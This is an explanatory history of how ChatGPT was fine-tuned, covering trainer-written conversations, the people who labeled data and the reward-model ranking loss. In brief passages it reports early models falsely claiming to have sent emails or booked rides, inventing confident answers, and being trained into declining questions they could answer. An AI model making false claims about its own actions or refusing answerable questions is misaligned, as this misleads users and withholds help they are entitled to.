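A trainer writing a new conversation might open with the same request and, as the assistant, answer that three astronauts flew to the moon, walked on it and came home. As the user, the trainer then objects that one of them stayed in the ship. The assistant agrees, apologizes, and retells the story with two astronauts on the ground and one in orbit, still in words for a small child. The user asks why the third astronaut didn't get a turn, and the assistant explains that somebody had to look after the ship that would take them all home.

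The converted example teaches the model to carry out a request. The old dataset had thousands of examples like it, covering a wide range of tasks, but none of them showed what happens after an answer. The conversation has three assistant messages, and the model can learn from each one how to continue everything above it. The apology shows the model how to accept the parts of an objection that are right and correct its answer. To write the last reply, the model has to work out who "he" is from the earlier messages and keep to a child's vocabulary, which the user mentioned only once, at the start.

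The trainer had to write the mistake in order to correct it, so a model that trains on all three assistant messages is trained to make the mistake as well as to correct it. This could be avoided by using the faulty message only as context and training on the replies after it, or by having trainers write the mistakes as user messages, so that the assistant only makes corrections. Nothing public shows how OpenAI handled this, or how often, if at all, it asked trainers to write mistakes.

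The first sample conversation in the announcement shows the finished model doing this kind of work. A user pastes in some code and asks how to fix it. ChatGPT asks what the code should do and whether there is more of it. The user replies that it is "just part of it" and that the error never surfaces, which makes sense only in light of the earlier messages. ChatGPT follows the exchange and suggests that the program never closes a certain channel (a link for passing data between parts of a program), but the second statement of the pasted code does close it.

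Jan Leike told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI asked much the same of ChatGPT as of InstructGPT, but that some requirements were specific to dialogue. The model should ask a follow-up question when a request is unclear, make clear that it is an AI system, and not claim an identity or abilities it doesn't have. The code sample in OpenAI's announcement fits the first requirement, but in the same announcement OpenAI acknowledged that its models usually guess what the user meant. If the trainers' conversations contained many clarifying questions, the model did not reliably learn to ask them.

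### Suggestions from a model

OpenAI gave the trainers model-written suggestions "to help them compose their responses", so they did not have to write every assistant message from scratch. The announcement gives no further details about the suggestions. Trainers may have seen a full draft of the next reply, several drafts to choose from, or suggestions only on request.

In any of these arrangements the trainer could ignore the suggestion, edit it or keep it, and each choice gives a different kind of data. A trainer who ignores it produces the same kind of demonstration as an InstructGPT labeler. A trainer who keeps it whole approves a model's reply for ChatGPT to imitate, which is very close to FeedME's use of top-rated model answers. So the supervised stage of ChatGPT's training may have worked partly like FeedME, depending on how often trainers accepted the suggestions.

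Speed is the obvious reason to offer trainers model-written suggestions, but an argument from John Schulman points to a second. In 2024, Patel asked him whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman doubted that human-written data alone would have been enough, because a model has trouble fitting even very high-quality data of that kind perfectly. He thought anyone not using reinforcement learning would want people to edit the model's own output. He was describing a substitute for reinforcement learning, not the suggestions tool, but his reasoning also applies to the tool, since a model draft that a trainer has repaired is likely to be closer to what the model can write than something the trainer composed alone.

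When trainers use a model's drafts, the model's habits and errors can get back into its training data. A fluent draft is tempting to accept, and it may contain a false statement that the trainer has no reason to doubt.

At the beginning, one of the InstructGPT models that OpenAI was selling would have been a natural choice to write the suggestions. Later in the year the team had early versions of the chat assistant. If those wrote the suggestions, each version helped write the examples used to train the next.

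### When the trainer knows more than the model

In its list of ChatGPT's faults, OpenAI warned that demonstrations can mislead a model because they reflect what the trainer knows rather than what the model knows.

A trainer can teach the model to make things up even when everything she writes is true. Suppose that, playing the user, she asks when the library in her home town opened, and then, playing the assistant, answers 1931 because she remembers the plaque by the door. If the model never came across that date in its original training, it can't learn from this example how to find such dates. But from this example and others like it, it can learn to answer questions about obscure dates without hesitating. When a user later asks about the library in some other town, the model makes up a date.

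Trainers can also teach the model to withhold answers it could have given. A trainer who doesn't know the melting point of some metal might write a reply in which the assistant says it isn't sure, even though the model was trained on far more chemistry than she has read and could have given the right figure. OpenAI reported a similar trade-off in the same list, writing that training the model to be more cautious makes it decline questions it can answer correctly.

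The right demonstration would give the date if the model has learned it and admit ignorance if it hasn't, but the trainer can't tell which applies. Writing both sides of the conversation probably makes this worse, because people tend to invent questions they can answer, so the questions reflect what the trainer knows, not what the model has learned. The model-written suggestions could have helped a little by showing the trainer what the model would have written, but a trainer who can't check a draft may approve a confident error.

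Schulman was optimistic about the underlying problem when he discussed it in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, on Chauhan's reinforcement learning podcast, TalkRL. He thought that an instruction-following model dealt well with questions at the core of its knowledge. It could also recognize some questions it couldn't answer, such as those about current events, because OpenAI had trained it to. But it would inevitably be inaccurate at the edge of its knowledge.

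He also pointed out that a language model's next-token predictions are well calibrated, meaning that tokens given a probability of 80% turn out to be right about 80% of the time. He concluded that the model already has the information it needs to express doubt, and that getting it to do so about as well as a person does was not an insurmountable problem. On this view, the library example is flawed because it contains only the trainer's uncertainty, while the model needs to learn to report its own.

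### From a web browser to a chatbot

WebGPT, the project that ChatGPT grew out of, had largely avoided this problem. It was a language model that OpenAI connected to a text-only web browser. It could search, scroll, click on links and quote passages, and then it wrote an answer that cited what it had quoted. Schulman told Chauhan that one motive was GPT-3's poor reliability on facts. The team began with trivia questions, where web search easily improved the model's accuracy. It then moved to questions that need long answers, taken from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. These covered science, history and current events, and the people who judged the answers often knew nothing about the topic, so the citations helped them judge.

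The citations also gave the model the passages that the person demonstrating the task had relied on. She wrote her answer from pages she had found and quoted, and the model had those quotations in its input. If the library question had come up in WebGPT, one of the quotations would have contained the date, and the model would have learned to copy a date from a source.

The team otherwise trained WebGPT with the same three steps as InstructGPT. Schulman called this a fairly standard methodology, adapted from earlier work on human preferences. Schulman, who had worked on browsing before ChatGPT, told Chauhan that he had not been a core contributor to InstructGPT and had mostly helped with the reinforcement learning infrastructure and some training details.

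Schulman told Patel that after the first version of WebGPT, it was clear to the team that the next should be conversational, because people nearly always want to ask follow-up questions and the model sometimes needs to ask what they mean. Google had already published papers on two chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, which Schulman saw as something like base models specialized for chat. They were very good at it, but people used them mostly for fun, with the model pretending to be some persona. He wanted something more functional that could, for instance, help him refactor his code (reorganize it without changing what it does). The assistant his team built on GPT-3.5 soon turned out to be good at helping with code, which was one of the things that excited them.

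That assistant could still browse. The team later played browsing down because the model's internal knowledge was so good that browsing was no longer its most interesting feature, and the announcement does not mention it. Schulman did not connect this decision with the trouble over demonstrations, but the two are related. Without the browser, the model had to answer from what it had learned in training, and trainers had to write answers without knowing what that was.

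The team gave the assistant to friends and family for a while and considered a public release. Schulman told MIT Technology Review that the testers liked the product. Liam Fedus said he had thought the odds were against the team because so many people had already tried to build a general-purpose chatbot, but that the private test had given them some confidence. It isn't clear whether any of the testers' conversations went into the training data.

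The instruction-tuned versions of GPT-4 were then drawing attention away from chat. Schulman remembered them as occasionally amazing but clearly unreliable. They made a lot up, some of their output was "pretty unhinged", and they weren't ready for release. His team kept working on the chat models and eventually mixed the chat and instruction datasets, hoping to get the best of both.

The announcement's acknowledgments also support this merger, though only mildly, since they list 87 people. They include nine of the WebGPT paper's 18 authors and nine of the InstructGPT paper's 20. Three people (Schulman, Jacob Hilton and Long Ouyang) are in both groups.

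Schulman discussed this history again in January 2025, at a Stanford seminar he gave with Barret Zoph, who is also in the acknowledgments. The abstract in Stanford HAI's event listing, *ChatGPT and the Art of Post Training* (2025), follows ChatGPT from "initial prototypes" to a large-scale product. It names fine-tuning for conversational behaviour among the challenges but gives no numbers.

### Why chat was easier to label

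Schulman thought chat data was better because the instruction-following task was, in his view, poorly defined for both the model and the person labeling the data. The task amounted to completing a text "in a nice or helpful way".

For example, suppose a customer had typed the first half of an angry letter to a landlord and stopped. The labeler could finish the letter in the same tone, finish it more politely, or comment on it. All three are nice or helpful in some sense, so two labelers might reasonably choose differently. In a chat, the user is talking to the assistant and would have said what the letter was for, and if not, the assistant could ask.

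According to Schulman, people also found it much easier to see what the model was supposed to do in the chat task, because they already had an intuitive sense of what a helpful robot should be like. He said this gave the model a much more coherent personality and made it easier to get sensible behaviour. The effect on personality is plausible, since every reply in the chat data comes from the same assistant, even when the reply contains a poem or an advertisement.

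This is Schulman's recollection, about a year and a half after the release, of why his own project worked. OpenAI could have supported it with figures, such as how often two trainers agreed about chat replies and about instruction replies, but Schulman mentioned none. Leike's list of dialogue behaviours also suggests that trainers didn't rely on intuition alone, and that OpenAI had decided in some detail how the helpful robot should act.

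If Schulman was right, converting the InstructGPT data changed more than the format, because it presented examples that labelers had written for a vague task as one assistant's replies to a user. But it couldn't change the answers, so any confusion over what the labelers were supposed to write would still be in them.

### How much conversation went in

OpenAI did not give the number of conversations, and a count alone would understate their share of the mixture, because the old answers were so short. If every old answer had been of median length, the old set would have contained about 260,000 tokens of answers. If each new conversation had four assistant messages of 100 tokens, 650 conversations would have matched that total. The length of the new conversations is a guess, and the old total was probably a good deal higher, because a few long answers add a lot. Still, a few thousand conversations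 could easily have supplied most of the text that the model learned to imitate.

Schulman also described a case where a tiny amount of data was enough to correct the model's behavior. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or suggest that they could call an Uber. The team collected examples, something like 30 as he recalled, in which the model explains that it can't do such things. These worked even when the team mixed them with all the other data, and the model also became more honest about many abilities that the examples didn't cover. Schulman did not say whether this was before or after the release.

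He told the story as an example of how well these models generalize. It means that outside readers of the announcement can't reliably infer the effect of a difference in the data from the size of that difference.

### Whether the difference was slight

OpenAI's phrase is defensible. "Slight" describes the data collection setup, not how much the data achieved. As with InstructGPT, people wrote answers, people ranked answers, and OpenAI applied the same algorithm at the end. WebGPT had also used this procedure, so both of the efforts that OpenAI merged shared it.

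Training on conversations might have required a different method. Schulman told Chauhan that OpenAI could use a simple kind of reinforcement learning because each task had a single step, in which the model responds to a query and the response gets a reward. If the reward came only at the end of a long conversation, he said, OpenAI couldn't use exactly the same method. He had not yet seen a case in his own area that required the change. In the announced procedure, trainers ranked alternatives for one message at a time, so ChatGPT's training remained single-step.

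OpenAI was also deliberately modest about ChatGPT. Fedus told MIT Technology Review that the team "didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance". According to a news report that Willison (2023), a software developer, quoted on his blog, the release was so quiet that many employees who hadn't worked on it did not notice. Some who did bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT passed a million users within five days.

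The evidence against the phrase comes largely from the same people. Three months after OpenAI called the change in data slight, Fedus explained that he and his colleagues hadn't wanted to oversell ChatGPT, then added, "As it turned out, the conversational data had a big positive impact". By his account, they had not changed much else.

OpenAI also had reason to expect this. Shortly before the release, Schulman had told Chauhan that the quality of human feedback data often matters more than various details of the algorithm. By that standard, "the same methods as InstructGPT" describes the less important half of the work. Schulman also told Patel that the team found chat models clearly easier to use while still developing them, so the benefit cannot have been a complete surprise.

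The phrase also led readers to the wrong documents. In *ChatGPT is awesome and scary*, Vincent wanted to work out whose data had gone into the model. He quoted the sentence about slight differences and took it to refer to the InstructGPT blog post, paper and model card. That was sensible, and there was little else to read. But the human data described in those documents is the older demonstrations and rankings, and none of them cover the trainers' conversations.

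Fedus also said that the team had "tuned the training process a bit", although the announcement mentioned differences only in data collection. The tuning may have been trivial, such as a new learning rate, which a blog post would not normally list. If it was more significant, "same methods" was a little too strong.

The phrase "slight differences" seems a fair description of what OpenAI did, but it doesn't help explain why ChatGPT was better than its predecessors. OpenAI probably wasn't trying to hide the conversations, since it described them in the next two sentences. But a rival lab that took "slight" at face value would have copied the algorithm carefully and given too little thought to the conversations.

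The evidence for how much the conversations mattered is still what people have said about them. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the conversations and have people compare the results. Fedus's "as it turned out" sounds as though OpenAI had run a test like this, or had simply watched people's reactions after the release, but OpenAI has not published a comparison. The closest public substitute for a model trained without the conversations is text-davinci-003, a poor one because it may differ from ChatGPT in other ways too. Schulman's opinion that text-davinci-003 would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT makes the effect sound smaller than Fedus did. Fedus may have been thinking of qualities that standard benchmarks don't measure well, such as ChatGPT's greater readiness to infer what a user intends, which Schulman mentioned to MIT Technology Review.

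## Who the trainers were

OpenAI's announcement gave no details about its "AI trainers", including how many there were or what they earned. Outsiders have had to rely on the InstructGPT paper, which has an appendix on its labelers, and on news reports from early 2023 about OpenAI's contractors. Depending on the source, the trainers were about 40 freelancers, three dozen workers in Kenya, or hundreds of new recruits in Latin America and Eastern Europe.

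### InstructGPT's labelers

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labeled data to AI developers. The same contractors produced the training data and did the main evaluations. The researchers kept the team small so they could stay in close contact with its members, who worked on the task full-time.

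Forty people were enough to produce InstructGPT's training data. If they shared the work evenly, each wrote about 320 demonstrations and made 830 rankings. For each ranking, the labeler first gave every reply a mark from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, then put the replies in order. If a ranking took a quarter of an hour, which is a guess, each labeler would have needed about five weeks of full-time work for the rankings. A small team could therefore have produced a similar amount of data for ChatGPT, so nobody can infer the number of trainers from the model's quality or success.

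Candidates had to pass a screening test to join the team. They flagged prompts and replies that might provoke strong negative feelings and ranked replies to customers' prompts, and the researchers compared the results with their own answers to the same tasks. Candidates also replied to a few delicate prompts, and the researchers scored each reply from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech, a question the researchers used because they could not legally hire by demographic group. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers on both flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 for the written replies, but the final choice was subjective.

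The test therefore favoured people who already judged text much as OpenAI's researchers did. That makes sense for a company that wants consistent data, but it bears on how far the labelers' preferences would apply to other people.

Ouyang and colleagues also sent the labelers a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 answered. Fourteen were under 35, and 17 had a bachelor's or master's degree. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and the others came from seven countries, apparently one person from each. Ouyang and colleagues write that the labelers mostly came from the US or Southeast Asia. Filipinos and Americans add up to only 39%, so this is true only if Bangladesh, which is in South Asia, is counted as Southeast Asian. Ten of the 19 gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, so some of the Bangladeshis may have described themselves that way. About half the team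 did not answer, so these percentages are only a rough guide to the whole team.

In the same survey, 17 of the 19 agreed that their pay was fair and nobody disagreed. Six found the work repetitive.

### What the labelers were told

The labelers had an onboarding process, detailed written instructions for each task, and a shared chat room where the researchers answered their questions. The researchers revised the instructions as the project went on.

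Ouyang and colleagues published a long excerpt from these instructions, but it comes from the final evaluations, in which labelers were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. When they labeled the training data, they were told to put helpfulness to the user first. The excerpt therefore doesn't show the priorities used to train InstructGPT.

The excerpt is still useful because it is detailed. Labelers should prefer an answer that corrects a false premise to one that goes along with it. For example, if asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should not reply that the reason isn't totally clear. Labelers should mark down long and rambling answers, though ChatGPT's trainers evidently came to like long ones. In borderline cases, labelers should ask themselves which reply they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

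Even with this guidance, the labelers often disagreed. Those who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarization, the researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4% of the time. Two people choosing between two replies at random would agree about half the time.

The separate group of judges who produced no training data agreed with each other more often, 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. They came from the same vendors but had not taken the screening test. Ouyang and colleagues do not explain the difference. The screened group may have been more varied, since the researchers had tried to cover many cultural groups, or the two groups may have judged different material.

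### Whether the same 40 people trained ChatGPT

The people who labeled data for InstructGPT helped to train ChatGPT, because OpenAI mixed the InstructGPT dataset into the new dialogue data. OpenAI has not identified ChatGPT's trainers, so there is no way to check whether the same people also wrote the new conversations and ranked the chatbot's replies. The words "same methods as InstructGPT" could suggest that they did, and it would have been sensible to keep people who had already passed the test and knew the instructions. The change of title from "labeler" to "AI trainer" is no evidence either way.

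OpenAI does not generally name the firms that supply its workers, according to Perrigo's 2023 investigation for TIME, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. The InstructGPT paper, by Ouyang and colleagues, was an exception and named Upwork and Scale AI.

### The Kenyan workers

Perrigo's investigation, the best-known report on the people behind ChatGPT, describes Kenyan workers who did different work from OpenAI's trainers, though many readers came away thinking these workers had trained the chatbot. Perrigo interviewed four of them and reviewed hundreds of pages of documents, including payslips.

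The workers were employees of Sama, a San Francisco firm that labels data for technology companies and has staff in Kenya, Uganda and India. In late 2021, OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Around three dozen people worked in three teams, one for each subject. In November 2021, OpenAI began sending Sama tens of thousands of passages of text, much of which appeared to come from the worst parts of the internet.

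OpenAI wanted the labels to train a detector. A model trained on enough passages labeled "violence" or "hate speech" can learn to recognize new ones, and OpenAI could then use it to check text before it reached a user. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to TIME that the Sama workers had contributed to such a tool and that the company eventually built it into ChatGPT. This fits OpenAI's announcement, which describes an "external content filter" that works alongside the chatbot.

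This kind of label can't replace a ranking. A Sama worker would give the same label to four explanations of the moon landing, even if one was much better than the others, because none of them contains abuse, hate or violence.

The dates also suggest that Sama's staff didn't rank the chatbot's replies. Sama decided in February 2022 to end its work for OpenAI and delivered its last labels in March, while Schulman's team worked on the chat assistant for most of that year. Sama's staff could have ranked the chatbot's replies only at the very start of the project, under contracts that covered other work.

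Their work could have affected the language model itself in one way. The spokesperson said it had also contributed to efforts to remove toxic material from the training data of tools like ChatGPT. But the text and code used to train the GPT-3.5 series dated from before the fourth quarter of 2021, and OpenAI sent Sama the first passages in November of that year. The labels would have come late for filtering that data, though OpenAI could have used them on the smaller fine-tuning datasets or for later models.

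The claim that Kenyan workers ranked ChatGPT's replies is almost certainly wrong, but they did help make the product safer. The two kinds of work are easy to confuse because people call both "training". For example, B&T's *Kenyan workers earning less than $3 per hour trained ChatGPT*, a news story based on Perrigo's, opens by saying that Kenyan workers trained the chatbot, then correctly describes the labeled examples that helped a tool pick out bad content. (It also gives the wage as less than three Australian dollars a day, although its headline gives an hourly figure.) The similar numbers of workers, "around three dozen" in Kenya and "about 40" contractors for InstructGPT, may have added to the confusion. The groups seem to have been separate, since none of the labelers who answered the InstructGPT survey gave their nationality as Kenyan.

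According to Perrigo, Sama's workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of their work. Three of the four workers he interviewed said they were expected to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and all four described lasting mental harm from what they had read. Sama disputed some of this, saying the target was 70 passages, workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour, and individual counselling was available. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support.

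The relationship between Sama and OpenAI ended over a different project. Sama had begun collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI, and said that OpenAI's further instructions referred to illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication. Perrigo found no sign that the images were related to ChatGPT.

### A thousand new contractors

A week after the TIME investigation, Semafor's *OpenAI has hired an army of contractors to make basic coding obsolete* (2023) reported that OpenAI had hired about 1,000 remote contractors over the previous six months, in regions such as Latin America and Eastern Europe. Semafor attributed the figure to people familiar with the matter, and OpenAI declined to comment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently said the company had 375 employees.

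The six months began in about late July 2022, roughly four months before ChatGPT's release. Some of these people could have worked on ChatGPT, but Semafor did not report how many had started by November, or whether any had written conversations for the chatbot or ranked its replies.

About 60% of the new contractors, or 600 people, did "data labeling", which Semafor described as creating sets of images, audio clips and other information for training AI tools or autonomous vehicles. This seems to describe the industry in general rather than their work for OpenAI, since OpenAI was not building cars. Ranking a chatbot's replies would normally count as data labeling too, so the category neither supports nor rules out a link with ChatGPT.

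Semafor reported that the other 40% were programmers producing examples from which models could learn software engineering. One developer in South America described a five-hour unpaid test in which he had to explain in written English how he would approach a coding problem and then solve it. If he found a bug, he had to fix it and also describe what was wrong and how to correct it. This is close to what a good assistant does when a user pastes in faulty code. However, the developer had not yet heard whether he had the job, and Semafor connected the work with the future of Codex, OpenAI's programming model.

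The report shows that OpenAI was using a much larger workforce by January 2023, which makes it less likely that the original 40 contractors did all the work on ChatGPT. But OpenAI may have recruited the thousand contractors for its next models while a small team finished ChatGPT. Nobody outside the company can confirm whether they helped train the version released in November 2022.

### Reviewers and their guidelines

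OpenAI said more about these people on 16 February 2023, after users had complained that some of ChatGPT's answers were politically biased or offensive. *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) uses yet another name for them, "reviewers". They rate possible replies to a range of example inputs, following guidelines from OpenAI, and the model generalizes from their ratings to the inputs of real users.

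Some of the guidance is specific, such as not completing requests for illegal content, and some is broad, such as not taking a position on controversial topics. OpenAI held weekly meetings with the reviewers to answer questions and clarify the guidance, much as the InstructGPT researchers had done in their chat room. The post does not mention reviewers writing conversations, so it is probably a simplified account. It also describes the process "as of today", in February, so some details may not apply to the model released in November.

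OpenAI again gave no number, vendor, country or rate of pay for the reviewers. It said it was working on sharing aggregated demographic information about them, because their backgrounds could be a source of bias. Ouyang and colleagues had published that kind of information for InstructGPT with their paper.

With the post, OpenAI shared "a portion" of its guidelines, the part about political and controversial topics. The philanthropic platform data.org lists the document as *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines* and says it was used in ChatGPT's fine-tuning. Kopytoff (2023) reported some of the contents in *‘I can’t answer that’*, for *Fortune* magazine. Under the guidelines, ChatGPT should decline to write content that promotes hatred or glorifies violence. It can argue for burning more fossil fuels if a user asks. If a user asks for an argument in favour of genocide or terrorist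 attacks, it should not make the case in its own voice, but it can describe arguments that historical people and movements have made.

The document is dated July 2022, about four months before ChatGPT's release. One would expect this, since trainers need their instructions before a model is released, but timboucher.ca's *Response to OpenAI's How AI Systems Should Behave, Who Gets to Decide* (2023) calls the date weird because ChatGPT was not yet public. The date also fits Schulman's recollection that outside users were testing early versions of the chat model for some months before the release. The blog post's better complaint is that OpenAI offered transparency about its intentions and progress when the writer wanted to know its methods.

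A more serious problem with the document is that OpenAI updated it in December, after the launch, based on what it had learned. The public version is therefore not quite the one that trainers had while preparing the November model. Fortune (2023) also mentioned the December changes in a second article, but neither article describes them.

ChatGPT's trainers must have had different instructions from InstructGPT's labelers about potentially harmful requests. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to put helpfulness first in the training data, and they let their model follow such requests. They planned to explore refusals in later work. OpenAI said in its November 2022 announcement that it had made efforts to have ChatGPT refuse inappropriate requests.

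The old demonstrations were still in the mixture, though. OpenAI didn't say whether it had removed the ones that conflicted with the new policy. If it hadn't, the model could have learned from an InstructGPT example to comply with a request and from a newer conversation to decline the same kind of request.

In May 2024, OpenAI published a fuller set of rules called the Model Spec. It intended them as guidelines for researchers and data labelers, and based parts of them on documents it had already used for RLHF (OpenAI, 2024). One of the assistant's objectives is to "Reflect well on OpenAI". Some of the rules may date back to the instructions for ChatGPT's first trainers, but it is hard to tell from the Model Spec which ones do.

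### How much the choice of people matters

Not knowing who ranked ChatGPT's replies would be a large gap in the account of its training if reward models learned mainly the rankers' personal tastes. In an experiment that bears on this, Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, of about eight people each if all 40 took part. They trained a reward model on four groups' rankings and tested how well it predicted the fifth group's preferences, leaving out each group in turn. They ran the whole procedure with three random seeds.

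The reward models predicted the preferences of labelers in their training groups 72.4 ± 0.4% of the time, and those of labelers in the group left out of training 69.6 ± 0.9% of the time. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so the models lost roughly an eighth of their advantage over guessing when predicting the choices of new people.

A reward model learns something like the average taste of the people in its training data. It has no information about who did each ranking, so it can't learn that one labeler likes jokes and another hates them. The small loss means the average taste of about 32 labelers was a good guide to the taste of the other eight. If OpenAI had recruited several hundred more people in the same way and given them the same instructions, the reward model would probably have been much the same.

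It's much less clear what would happen with people recruited and instructed differently. The labelers in all five groups appear to have passed the same screening test, which selected people who agreed with OpenAI's researchers. They also had the same instructions and could ask the same researchers for help. Some of the agreement between the groups must come from these shared conditions. The judges who had not taken the test also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 by a wide margin, but this is only a partial check because the choice was easy. People with very different political views can agree that a short story about a frog is better than a list of further story assignments.

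An average over all prompts can also hide strong disagreement about a few of them. Most of the customers' prompts asked for things like stories, ideas and rewrites. Replies with sexual or violent content, moral judgments or harmful advice were too rare in this data for the team to find significant differences between models. On subjects like abortion, which OpenAI covered in ChatGPT's guidelines, a different group might rank replies quite differently but change the overall figure by less than a point.

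Hiring more trainers tends to cancel out their personal quirks, but it doesn't remove a preference that nearly all of them share, such as a liking for long answers. To save money, OpenAI had most of the InstructGPT comparisons judged by a single contractor each, so there was usually no second opinion to show where people disagreed.

The InstructGPT labelers generally skipped evaluations for which they lacked the expertise. A programmer can tell that a piece of code will fail when another labeler might see only a confident explanation, so a pool with hundreds of programmers could have taught a reward model things that the original 40 labelers could not. The experiment with five groups did not test the effect of labelers' skill, which is separate from their taste.

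Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a particular group, and did not claim that their labelers represented people in general. They said that the instructions, the people giving them, and the fact that labeling was a paid job all influenced the labelers' preferences. They also counted their own preferences among those the model followed, because they wrote the rules and settled the edge cases. On that view, the new rules about refusals may have changed ChatGPT more than any change of staff. They said that the exact effect of different instructions needed more study. Their own experiment could not measure it, because all five groups had worked for the same researchers on the same project.

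## Ranked replies and the reward models

ChatGPT's trainers did the same job at this stage as InstructGPT's labelers, ranking several replies to one input from best to worst. The input was usually a customer's prompt for InstructGPT and a conversation between a trainer and the chatbot for ChatGPT.

### Ranking a reply in the middle of a conversation

OpenAI had trainers rank several alternatives to a randomly chosen message from the chatbot. It did not say whether they also ranked the original message.

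Suppose a trainer tries the moon-landing conversation on the chatbot. The chatbot wrongly says all three astronauts walked on the moon, and the trainer objects that one of them stayed in the ship. The chatbot replies, and the conversation goes on. OpenAI later picks that reply and generates four alternatives. In the first, the chatbot admits the mistake and retells the story in easy words. In the second, it admits the mistake but talks about the command module and lunar orbit. In the third, it gives a good, simple account of the landing but ignores the objection. In the fourth, it insists that all three men walked on the moon.

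The account that ignores the objection would have been a fine answer to the opening request, but it is a poor one here. A reward model can learn this only if its input includes the whole conversation as well as the reply, so the score now applies to a reply at a particular point in a conversation.

InstructGPT's reward model had already been trained on some conversations. About one customer prompt in twelve was a chat, and Ouyang and colleagues report that these averaged 386 tokens, about three times as long as requests to generate text. But the earlier lines in such a prompt were often a pattern for the model to copy. In one of the paper's sample prompts, a sarcastic bot called Marv has already given two rude answers, and the model has to supply the next. In a trainer's conversation with the chatbot, the chatbot had written its own earlier replies, so the rankings could show which replies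 recovered well from the sort of mistake it tended to make.

Conversations also get long. Ouyang and colleagues filtered out prompts longer than about 1,000 tokens. That is plenty for a single request, but a conversation with a chatbot that gives long replies can reach it in a handful of exchanges. OpenAI must have either raised the limit for ChatGPT or shortened or dropped the longer conversations.

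When people rank alternatives for a single message, they can't see where each would have led, because the trainer's next message responded to the original reply and may make no sense after an alternative. This puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage. "How much does she know about space?" might lead to a better explanation two turns later, but it looks incomplete next to three finished explanations. This way of ranking may be part of the reason ChatGPT usually guessed what a user meant instead of asking.

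Anthropic, another AI company, had documented the same restriction in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (April 2022). The input could hold several turns of dialogue, but the model learned to write only the next reply. Training it over several turns would have required another model to play the human, which Anthropic left for future work.

The change from customers' prompts to trainers' conversations also had advantages. Ouyang and colleagues worried that their labelers, who had not written the prompts, might rank replies by a purpose the customer never had. They told labelers to skip inputs where the task was very unclear. A trainer ranking alternatives in her own conversation would know what she had wanted, although OpenAI did not say that trainers ranked their own conversations.

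OpenAI lost the variety of its customers' prompts. Customers bring their own problems to a model, and the InstructGPT team capped each customer's share of the prompts to keep the mixture broad. A trainer who writes one conversation after another types whatever comes to mind or whatever her instructions suggest. If few trainers asked about tax forms, the reward model had to score replies about them using what it had learned from other subjects.

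### From a ranking to a score

OpenAI published no formula for ChatGPT's reward models. The InstructGPT paper has one, and it works for conversations without any change. It writes the reward model's score for a reply $y$ to an input $x$ as $r_\theta(x,y)$. Training adjusts the model's parameters, $\theta$, to make this loss small:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,E\left[\log \sigma\left(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\right)\right]$$

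$K$ is the number of replies the labeler ranked, and $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs among those replies. In each pair, $y_w$ is the reply the labeler preferred and $y_l$ is the other. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between the two replies' scores into a number from 0 to 1, which one can read as the probability the reward model gives to the labeler's choice.

If the preferred reply scores 1.0 and the other 0.0, the difference is 1, the probability σ(1) is 0.731, and the loss for that pair is 0.313. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.269 and the loss rises to 1.313. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.693.

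Four ranked replies make six pairs. Suppose the trainer ranked the moon-landing alternatives in the order given above, and a half-trained reward model scores them 1.0, 0.0, 0.5 and −1.0.

| Preferred reply | Other reply | Score difference | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction in easy words | Correction in hard words | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| Correction in easy words | Account ignoring the objection | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.474 |
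| Correction in easy words | Denial | 2.0 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| Correction in hard words | Account ignoring the objection | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.974 |
| Correction in hard words | Denial | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| Account ignoring the objection | Denial | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.201 |

The average loss is 0.400. The reward model orders five of the six pairs correctly, and the one it gets wrong accounts for about 40% of the total loss. Training therefore pushes hardest on that pair, raising the score of the correction in hard words and lowering the score of the account that ignores the objection.

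The loss in this formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all four would not change it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the finished model's scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0. Scores for different inputs are only loosely comparable, because no labeler ranked a reply to one prompt against a reply to another. Training excluded tied pairs, so four replies with one tie yielded five pairs.

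### Why the pairs stay together

The InstructGPT team found that the reward model overfitted when all the pairs were shuffled into one dataset. Each reply in a ranking of four appears in three pairs, and each reply in a ranking of nine appears in eight. With the pairs scattered, the model adjusted to the same reply several times in a single pass over the data, which is much like making several passes.

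The team solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt in the same step, so that the model adjusts once to the whole ranking. Accuracy on rankings held back for checking improved a great deal. The method also took less computation, because the model reads each of the nine replies once instead of going through 36 pairs separately. Even so, a second pass over the dataset made the reward model visibly worse.

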